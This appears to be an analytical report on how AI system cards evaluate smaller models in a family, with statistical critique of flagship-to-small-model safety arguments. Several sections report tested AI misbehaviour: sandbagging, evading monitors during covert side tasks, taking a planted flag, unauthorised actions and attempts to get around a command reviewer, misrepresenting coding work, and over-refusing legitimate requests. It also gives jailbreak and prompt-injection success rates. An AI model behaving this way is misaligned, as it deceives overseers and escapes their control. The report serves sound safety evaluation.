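Haiku 4.5 also did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, on one test of social bias. When a question contained the information needed to answer it, Haiku 4.5 was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Haiku 3.5 and 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5. But it was much better than Haiku 3.5 at declining to guess when that information was missing. A report that covered only the flagship would not have included either change.

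In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, a smaller model did better than a larger one at a dangerous skill, attacking computer networks. OpenAI gave the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, 30 attempts each at five simulated networks. Without hints, the larger model never succeeded, while the mini broke into one network twice. With a rough plan of attack to follow, the larger model succeeded on two of the five networks and the mini on four, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had managed.

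OpenAI's main measure in this test was the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. By the standard formula, two successes in 30 attempts give

$$1-\frac{\binom{28}{12}}{\binom{30}{12}} \approx 0.65.$$

On that scenario, the mini therefore gets 65% and the larger model gets 0%. The gap depends on two successful runs, and a difference between zero and two successes in 30 runs could easily be due to chance. The results with hints are better evidence that the mini was more capable here. OpenAI says this is likely because the two models build solutions differently, with gpt-5-thinking typically producing shorter ones.

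OpenAI still concluded that no GPT-5 model reached the High level in cybersecurity, since the one network gpt-5-thinking-mini broke into unaided required only light skills. That conclusion seems reasonable, but testing only the larger model would have understated what the family could do. OpenAI gave no results on these networks for the even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano, though its conclusion covers the whole series.

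A single number for factual accuracy, for example, can make a small model look better than it is. OpenAI asked several model versions short factual questions without web access and reported how often each was right and how often it stated something false. If both figures are shares of all questions, the other figures in the table can be calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking-nano |
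|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 55% | 22% | 11% |
| False | 40% | 26% | 31% |
| No answer | 5% | 52% | 58% |
| False, as a share of answers given | 42% | 54% | 74% |

The mini made fewer false statements than the larger model because it declined to answer about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than the larger model. Declining is better than inventing an answer, so the lower rate of false statements is an advantage for some users, but it doesn't mean they can trust the mini's answers more.

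The appendix to the GPT-5 system card covers the three smallest versions of GPT-5 on four tests: two of harmful requests, one of jailbreaks and one of harmful requests that include images. OpenAI published no scores for these versions on sycophancy, which is how readily a model flatters or agrees with users. It ran its deception tests only on gpt-5-thinking, which METR and Apollo Research also examined. In April 2026, OpenAI added tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, and it again used gpt-5-thinking.

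This gap affects users because ChatGPT switched them to a mini version once they reached their usage limits. Someone could start a conversation with a model that OpenAI had tested for sycophancy and finish it with one for which the card gives no sycophancy result. Running the test on the mini would have taken little extra work, since OpenAI had already built it and graded it automatically.

OpenAI did more to cover the mini in biology. As a precaution, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability and applied the resulting filters to all traffic for both that model and gpt-5-thinking-mini. On two sets of difficult biology prompts, the mini gave safe answers 93.6% and 96.8% of the time, slightly more often than the larger model. OpenAI's statement about the filters' coverage doesn't mention the nano version, so developers using nano could not tell from it what protections applied.

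### Results carried over from a flagship

xAI described Grok 4 Fast as reasoning nearly as well as Grok 4 at a much lower cost. Customers can also turn its reasoning off to get the fastest answers, and xAI tested both modes for several kinds of behaviour. On a public test of whether models lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without it. When xAI added an instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. These are useful results for a customer who wants to save money by turning reasoning off.

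The card is inconsistent about whether the deployed model had that instruction. In one passage xAI wrote that it had added the instruction to Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed instructions contained nothing explicit about deception. The section on refusals also mentions a different model, "Grok 4 Code", so xAI may have reused text from another document, and readers can't be sure that every sentence describes Grok 4 Fast.

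To test Grok 4 Fast for dangerous capabilities, xAI removed the safeguards and ran the model with reasoning on. It scored 54.5% on the written questions from SecureBio's virology test and solved 30% of a set of hacking challenges without guidance. xAI concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities were close to but below Grok 4's.

But xAI did not list Grok 4's scores beside these, so readers can't check the comparison without a second document. The omission matters more because SecureBio, in results OpenAI included in the GPT-5 card, measured Grok 4 at 45.8% on the written virology questions, almost nine points below the score xAI reported for the smaller model. Differences in prompts or scoring could explain the gap, so it's weak evidence that Grok 4 Fast was ahead. A column with xAI's own scores for Grok 4 would have shown whether its claim held on each test.

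For autonomous hacking and for radiological and nuclear risks, xAI wrote only that its assessments were unchanged from Grok 4. If Grok 4 Fast is weaker than Grok 4 in each of these areas, Grok 4's assessment gives an upper limit and xAI had no need to repeat the work. The GPT-5 results on simulated networks show why a developer should support that assumption with at least one direct test in each area. xAI reported one for hacking, the challenges that Grok 4 Fast solved 30% of the time, but none for radiological or nuclear risks.

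OpenAI took a similar shortcut for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which gpt-5-thinking uses more computation by working on an answer in parallel. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests in this setting because it considered the ordinary results "strong proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the model was already close to the High level and extra computation could have pushed it over. Retesting when a score is close to a threshold is a sensible rule for smaller models too, since an error in the comparison matters most there.

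### Stronger protections for small models in 2026

Anthropic kept publishing separate cards for its cheaper models in 2026. In June it released Claude Sonnet 5, which it said did not advance its capability frontier. It still rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier Sonnet models, though very low.

By then Anthropic used different names for its levels of chemical and biological danger. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2, a higher threshold, covers help with developing new ones. In September, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, including filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

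The newer Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 was close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests for CB-1, and it scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, compared with 169.12 for the larger model. But Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 at the work needed to develop new weapons, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. The safeguards therefore match the models' ability to do this work more closely than their overall capability.

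Anthropic treated its smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as CB-1 and gave it the same biology and chemistry filters as Opus 5. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that the model launched on 7 October 2026 and costs about a quarter as much to run as Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 a year earlier with the lighter ASL-2 protections.

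Anthropic again used only automated tests to assess these abilities, because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, the model scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Haiku 4.5 did not have ASL-3 protections, so people could have used any dangerous ability that its tests missed. Light testing carries less risk for Haiku 5.5, because the protections would already be in place if the tests missed an ability at the CB-1 level.

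An error about CB-2 would matter more. Anthropic argues that Haiku 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 because it is well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which don't reach it either. Haiku did do better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but Anthropic found that it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, which makes the result less worrying. A report that relies on a larger model should include exceptions like this, so that readers can see where the assumed ranking failed and why the developer kept its conclusion.

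Cybersecurity safeguards differ between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for some high-risk hacking requests, according to CNA. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that these safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A customer who switches between the two models to save money will also get different safeguards, so a report on a model family should list each model's safeguards.

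Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's alignment separately from its capabilities, noting that a less capable model can still behave in unintended ways. It checked whether Haiku could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, which explains part of the difference and means the 6% understates what it could do if it were willing. However, the monitor also caught most of Haiku's actual attempts.

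### How small-model reports age

Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's newest small model for a year, and attacks improved during that time. In the model's October 2025 card, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants on a Gray Swan test of resistance to hidden instructions. When Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and two government institutes in October 2026, attackers succeeded against Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the first result was wrong. But a customer who chose the model because of its card would have had an outdated picture of its security a year later.

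Haiku 5.5 did much better on the newer benchmark, where attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time, though it was less robust than Opus 5.5, at 1.0%. Most of the remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use, so the average may understate the risk in one of its main uses. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products, and those protections should lower the rate for some customers.

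The numbers come from summaries that Anthropic publishes beside its full cards. Each summary features different tests, with political even-handedness and honesty chosen for Sonnet 5.5, and election integrity and agent safety for Haiku 5.5. These choices explain each model well, but readers who want to compare the two need the full cards. Reporting the same five or six results for every model would make the summaries more useful to customers deciding which size to buy.

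### Models that users can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up much of its control over the model. Users can fine-tune it to remove its refusals and run it without filters. They can also keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a serious danger. A report on such a model has to cover what it could do after other people modify it.

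Several of the safeguards for closed models would not work for an open-weight release. xAI relied on input filters and a fixed safety instruction for Grok 4 Fast, but people running the model on their own computers could leave both out. OpenAI planned to ban users who persistently asked GPT-5 for help with biological weapons, but it couldn't ban someone with a downloaded copy. Good scores with these protections on are therefore poor evidence about an open-weight model, even if they are accurate for a closed one.

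OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power might. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and stayed below the High level in both areas. In biology it may have been slightly ahead of other developers' open-weight models, but OpenAI did not consider this a substantial advance.

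Training the larger model on the dangerous skill is a stronger test than measuring refusals or testing a helpful-only model. Relying on that result for the smaller model is also a reasonable way to save work, because if an attacker can't get the larger model to High, the smaller one is less likely to reach it. Testing the smaller model directly would still give stronger evidence, since it is cheaper to fine-tune and more people can run it.

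The comparison with other open-weight models measures how much danger one release adds to what is already available. If every developer adds only a little to the last release, each can report a small increase while the total danger keeps growing. The comparison with the High level avoids this problem because the level doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. However, OpenAI could test only the fine-tuning methods it knew in August 2025, and people can apply later methods to the copies they kept.

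## Can tests on a larger model stand in for tests on a smaller one?

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could through training, found that the model stayed below the High level, and applied that result to the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers often make the same argument in system cards. If a larger model is below some level of dangerous capability and a smaller model scores lower on related tests, they conclude that the smaller model is below that level too. They have a practical reason to do this, since tests for the highest levels can take days of computation and a lot of experts' time. In 2026 OpenAI relied on this argument for GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, and its system cards give no scores for any of the three on the Critical tests in biology.

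### What the argument needs

Suppose a single scale measured the dangerous ability. Let *T* be the level at which the danger begins, *L* the larger model's ability and *S* the smaller model's. The smaller model's distance below the level is then

$$T-S=(T-L)+(L-S).$$

The developer measures *T* − *L* by running the demanding tests on the larger model, and estimates *L* − *S* from cheaper tests that both models take. If the larger model fell far short of the level, a small error in comparing the two models doesn't matter, but if it only just fell short, the developer needs strong evidence that the smaller model is weaker.

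Real abilities don't fit on one scale, so the comparison between the two models depends on four conditions:

- The cheaper tests track the dangerous ability.
- The testers got the best performance out of both models.
- The smaller model had no special training in the dangerous skill.
- The gaps between the scores are larger than the measurement error.

Tests that track the danger are hard to find when two capability levels differ in kind. OpenAI defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up new routes. Its biology tests for High require a model to find mistakes in laboratory work, while those for Critical require predictions about proteins and viruses. One model could easily be worse than another at troubleshooting but better at prediction.

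Unequal elicitation can distort either model's score. A small model that refuses many questions looks weaker than it is. A large model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, makes the upper limit for the small one too low. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo Research gave it an incentive to answer wrongly, which is fairly reassuring. GPT-6 Astra, however, could underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI prompted it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score from Astra a less secure upper limit.

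A smaller model with specialized training can outperform a more generally capable one on a narrow task. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests compared models with Ledidi, a free program built to design DNA sequences. Astra's designs beat Ledidi's only 11.3% of the time. Ledidi is not a language model, but a small language model with the right training could have a similar advantage. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra. This makes such an advantage less likely, although different proportions of the same data could still produce different strengths.

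### Terra and Luna in the GPT-5.6 family

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated smaller models in a family High for the first time, in both biology and cybersecurity. Those ratings needed direct tests, because a smaller model may be well below a flagship that scores High. OpenAI therefore tested all three models. One test was a set of 63 hacking puzzles, which OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. The flagship, Sol, solved 96.7%, and the smaller models, Terra and Luna, also passed the High threshold.

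OpenAI relied on tests of Sol to assess the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave the model the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and a research set-up that could follow many leads in parallel for days. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI extended this finding to Terra and Luna on the grounds that they are smaller and scored lower on tests such as the hacking puzzles.

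The ranking is credible. On the puzzles, Luna scored between two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Terra scored above GPT-5.5 and below Sol. ExploitGym, in which models turn known flaws into working exploits, gave a similar order. Sol scored near the maximum on the puzzles, so its real lead may be larger than measured.

But these tests don't measure what held Sol back, which OpenAI says was mainly poor judgement about which leads deserved a lot of work and how to turn a crash into a usable attack. A hacking puzzle contains a flaw already known to be exploitable, and ExploitGym gives the model the flaw's location, so neither requires a model to choose among hundreds of leads that mostly go nowhere. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, because nothing suggests that Terra or Luna has better judgement than Sol, but the lower scores support it less directly than they seem to.

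The card also leaves unclear whether OpenAI tested Terra directly. Its overview describes both Sol and Terra as unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, but the detailed account covers only Sol's runs. If OpenAI did test Terra, those results would be better evidence than the argument it gave.

In biology, OpenAI published Critical test results only for Sol but concluded that none of the three models had reached the Critical level. It gave no explicit comparison to support that conclusion for the two smaller models. Two months later, it applied a stated rule to GPT-6 Luna: a model that scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test didn't need separate Critical tests. Terra would not have met that condition in July, because it scored highest of the three on tacit laboratory knowledge once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. That lead may be noise, but if a developer sets its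 rule before seeing the scores, it can't overlook an inconvenient exception, and readers can check whether it followed the rule.

### Was GPT-6 Luna weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Luna as High in biology. Its exemption from the Critical tests depended on four comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and for three of them a simple calculation shows how much of the gap could be luck. It treats every question as independent. If the models score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions, the standard error of the gap is

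$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

In virology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions in July. By September the test had 322 questions, and GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.555\times0.445}{350}+\frac{0.491\times0.509}{322}}\approx0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points, so the gap of 6.4 points is about 1.7 standard errors.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
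|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting (350 and 322 questions) | 55.5% | 49.1% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Published protocols (108 questions) | 43.5% | 34.9% | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 48.0% | 38.6% | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The calculation leaves out the tacit-knowledge test because OpenAI scores it by the model's most common answer in 32 attempts, and the formula doesn't suit that method.

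No single gap is convincing, because if the two models were equally good, Luna would still fall at least 1.7 standard errors behind by chance about 5% of the time, and at least 1.3 behind about 10% of the time. The three gaps together are stronger evidence. Adding them and dividing by the square root of three gives about 2.7 standard errors, and if the models were equally good, Luna would be at least that far behind less than 0.5% of the time.

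OpenAI's rule requires only that the smaller model score lower on all four tests, by any margin. If the two models were equally good, this would still happen by luck about once in 16 comparisons, assuming ties are rare and the tests are independent. Luna's scores are therefore better evidence than the rule requires. A stricter version could require a combined gap of at least two standard errors.

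The calculation ignores several factors that could raise or lower its results. If a model always got all three questions on a TroubleshootingBench procedure right or all three wrong, the test would have only 52 independent questions. The gap on that test would fall to about 1.0 standard error and the combined figure to about 2.3. But both models answered mostly the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably have a smaller error than the formula gives. OpenAI also seems to have averaged several runs, since 34.9% of 108 is not a whole number of questions, and averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers. The effect of dropping 28 virology questions between July and September depends on how hard they were.

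Refusals could matter more than all of this. OpenAI gives one score per test for GPT-6 Luna and doesn't say whether it counts refusals as correct. On a separate set of harmless biology requests, GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna also refused more of the test questions, its scores partly reflect caution.

Counting Astra's refusals as correct raised its scores by 7.3 points in virology, 4.0 on published protocols and 15.0 on TroubleshootingBench. If Luna's scores rose by the same amounts and GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed the same, Luna would score 56.4%, 38.9% and 53.6%, ahead of Sol on two of the three tests. This is an extreme assumption, because Sol refuses some questions too and a refused question isn't always one the model could have answered. But the score gaps used to exempt Luna are about the same size as the refusal effect OpenAI measured in Astra, a model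 of the same generation. Comparing helpful-only versions would have avoided the problem.

### Do the High tests predict the Critical results?

OpenAI ran the Critical biology tests on three models, so readers can check whether the models rank in the same order on both sets of tests. In the first test, a model sees 5,000 measured examples and then predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble. The second covers the protein mutations described earlier. In the third, a model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through 35 mammals' versions of a receptor. In the fourth, it predicts which mutations will appear next in a 30-day experiment with viruses that infect bacteria.

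| Critical test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Virus-shell assembly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Protein mutations | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

GPT-6 Sol beat Astra, the larger and generally more capable model, on two of the four tests. Astra's figures for cell entry and virus evolution come from a helpful-only version, which did better than the ordinary one. GPT-6 Sol beat the ordinary Astra on three tests. The older GPT-5.6 Sol predicted virus evolution better than both GPT-6 models.

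The High tests don't predict how these models do on the Critical tests well. On the High tests, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by 4.9 points in virology and 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, yet GPT-6 Sol did better on two of the Critical tests. Most of the differences are small, and some are probably noise. Still, if the High ranking is such a poor guide to which of these models does better on the Critical tests, GPT-6 Luna's lower High scores are weak evidence that it would also do worse on the Critical ones.

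The exemption looks much safer given how far GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the thresholds. Sol scored about half the threshold on protein mutations and little more than half on cell entry, so Luna could have been somewhat better than Sol and still been below Critical. Sol came closest on virus-shell assembly, where it fell 0.071 short. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on that test, so to reach the threshold Luna would have needed an improvement that none of these larger models had made.

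OpenAI was therefore probably right about Luna. It cited only the High comparison, but the Critical results for GPT-5.6 Sol support its conclusion more strongly. Testing Luna directly would also have been fairly easy, since these tests compare a model's predictions with existing laboratory results.

### When the flagship is above the level

Tests on a flagship that reaches a level can't show that a smaller model is below it. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI again used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference when it rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High but below Critical. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. The comparison for GPT-6 Sol shows only that it is similar to a model below Critical, and Luna's rating depends on two comparisons across two generations.

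That similarity depends partly on how many tokens the models used. GPT-6 Sol produced working exploits in 22.1% of ExploitGym challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol's best result was 30.3%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used many more tokens, and GPT-6 Sol did better when both used a similar number. An attacker who uses more computation might get better results from GPT-6 Sol than its maximum score indicates. OpenAI also assessed GPT-6 Sol and Luna with automated tests and did not have them attempt long attacks on real software, as it did with Astra.

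The choice of test also changes how close the smaller models seem to the flagship:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known browser-engine flaws (ExploitBench) | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Targets modelled on OpenAI's internal software | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

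OpenAI built the test of recently disclosed flaws because it worried that models had already seen the flaws in the public set during training. GPT-6 Sol scored about four-fifths as high as Astra on the public set and about a sixth as high on the newer one. Anyone who saw only the scores on the public set might think GPT-6 Sol was close to Astra's level, and perhaps close to Critical.

Memorisation may explain some of the difference, but the two tests are also scored differently. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 steps towards a full exploit and combines the results of five attempts, while the test of recent flaws counts only complete exploits. GPT-6 Sol may be good at the early steps and rarely complete the last ones, which would produce the same pattern without any memorisation.

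The newer test also has a weakness for comparing small models, because a score of zero doesn't show how close Luna came to succeeding. On the targets modelled on internal software, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each broke one of 22, so that test can't rank the three. Hard tests are most useful for finding out whether a model has reached a given level. To compare two models below that level, a developer also needs easier tests on which neither scores zero.

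Such a finding can go out of date quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision that both models in the November release are Critical in cybersecurity. Only eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical, so a customer who relied on that rating would have been wrong about the new version of Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to do so, but GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Yet Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Programming is clearly related to AI research, but this benchmark hardly separates two models that OpenAI placed on opposite sides of the High threshold. Either the benchmark misses skills that matter for self-improvement, or both models are close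 to the threshold and small differences decided the ratings. In either case, OpenAI had to assess Sol separately.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the High biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that the flagship may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. He says this is more a general concern about sandbagging than a reaction to these scores. If he is right, the error would affect both Astra's rating and that of any smaller model OpenAI cleared by comparison with it.

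Anthropic also compared models across generations when it used Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as references to place Haiku 5.5 below CB-2. Several references are safer than one, because underestimating one model then can't skew the whole comparison. But if Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the 5.5 models, can beat Mythos 5.1 on part of the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 isn't a reliable upper limit for Opus 5.5 either, and a CB-2 judgement on Opus 5.5 needs results from Opus 5.5 itself.

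### Behaviour and safeguards

Tests on a larger model can sometimes stand in for tests of a smaller model's abilities, because a more capable model can usually do what a less capable one can. OpenAI found in its September tests that behaviour doesn't follow capability in this way. Those tests include an updated version of the exercise with a planted flag. Every figure in the table is a rate of bad behaviour, and the message-board figures cover only runs in which the model found the board.

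| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tried to take the planted flag | 59.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contacted apparent fellow agents on a message board | 84% | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Took an unauthorised action after finding the board | 52% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna tried to take the planted flag in 19.7% of cases, about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna succeeded in about half of its attempts, compared with almost nine in ten for Sol. Lower ability may also explain some of the gap in attempts, since a model can't attack a weakness it hasn't detected. A developer that tested only Sol would have overestimated the problem in Luna. That mistake is fairly harmless for a safety decision, but it would mislead customers about the cheaper model.

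The message-board test produced a more worrying error. Astra and Luna never took the unauthorised action, but GPT-6 Sol took it in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. Tests on only the largest and smallest models would have missed the problem in the middle one. Luna's result is slightly less informative than Astra's, because Luna found the board in only 76% of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96%.

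The order differed again in a test where an automated reviewer blocked some of the models' commands and OpenAI checked whether they tried to get around it. Astra and GPT-6 Sol made no attempts. GPT-6 Luna made some, but none succeeded. Of the three GPT-6 models, Luna behaved best or tied for best on the message board test, and worst on this one.

Improvements from one generation to the next don't carry over evenly between sizes. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, while the older Luna did so a little more than three times as often as the newer one. Saying "GPT-6 is more honest" would be true of both sizes but would hide how much less Luna improved. In OpenAI's tests of whether models heed warnings, however, Luna improved much more than Sol.

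Some small-model failures come from a lack of skill. In OpenAI's test of care with a user's data, Luna failed in 27% of cases, Terra in 19% and Sol, the flagship, in 17%. When OpenAI also required the models to complete the task correctly, Luna succeeded in 32% of cases, Terra in 37% and Sol in 44%. Sol's results can't serve as a conservative estimate for Luna here, because they would make Luna look safer with a user's files than it is.

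Safeguards vary by size too. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models, without the outer classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written. For severe biology requests, Astra resisted 98.2% of the jailbreaks, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%, so attacks worked on Luna 15 times as often as on Astra. For cybersecurity, Astra resisted 91.5%, but Luna did better than Sol, with 87.5% to Sol's 79.8%. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher scores reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

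The jailbreak results also matter for capability ratings, because a smaller model can be less able to help with a biological weapon but more likely to comply when asked. If both models are rated High, an attacker might find it easier to get help from the smaller one. Evidence that Luna is less capable than Sol or Astra is therefore not enough to determine which of them poses the greatest risk to the public.

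OpenAI left GPT-6 Luna out of its tests of whether models can control their written reasoning, which could help them hide bad behaviour from a monitor. Controlling reasoning is an ability, so a larger model's result is at least a reasonable guide to a smaller model's. When Astra and GPT-6 Sol reasoned at similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 23.2%. Luna probably controls its reasoning less well than Astra does.

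The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work is harder to replace. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags for misbehaviour in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports no such simulation for Luna. Sol, Astra and Luna ranked in a different order from one behavioural test to the next, so neither Sol's result nor Astra's can show how often Luna would misbehave in the same work.

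## Do small models predict what a large model can do?

GPT-6 Luna wasn't given the Critical biology tests because of results from a larger model. Developers also use results from small models to predict what a large one will do before they train it. A flagship's main training run costs too much to repeat, so they use cheaper experiments to choose the model's size, data and design. With a reliable forecast, they would also know before the run ends whether the new model is likely to need stronger safeguards.

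Small models are a good guide to how well a large model will predict text, but a much poorer guide to its scores on particular tests, which safety decisions depend on.

### The scaling law for loss

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30.

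*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or compute. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The relationship is a power law, so with plenty of data, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model starts small or large.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that combines size and data:

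$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training data. *A* and *B* scale these two terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

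Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. With these values, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the size term by 54%, and multiplying the amount of data by ten cuts the data term by 48%. Neither change affects the other term, so a developer who only makes the model bigger soon gains very little.

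### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI used a simpler law that depends on training compute *C* alone:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c,$$

where *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that more compute can't remove. It fitted this curve to models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. It shows the match in a chart but gives no figure for the error.

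OpenAI also forecast something closer to a practical skill. HumanEval is a set of problems in which a model has to write short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha C^{-k},$$

where *α* and *k* are positive constants, and this *α* has nothing to do with the exponent in the loss formula. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A model that passes 1% of the time would then be followed by models that pass 10%, 32% and 56% of the time. The formula is smooth, but the pass rate would seem to take off after the first model.

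OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of this exercise and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI says its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the other five. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI had to leave out problems that one or more of its small models never solved, because it needed at least one success to estimate the logarithm of a pass rate. If a small model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The method therefore works for skills that small models already have to some degree. Dangerous capabilities often don't appear in small models at all, so the excluded problems are the kind for which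 a developer would most want a forecast.

GPT-4 also did much better than earlier models on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where performance had fallen as those models got larger. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for more of them before training future models.

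### Chinchilla and a failed extrapolation

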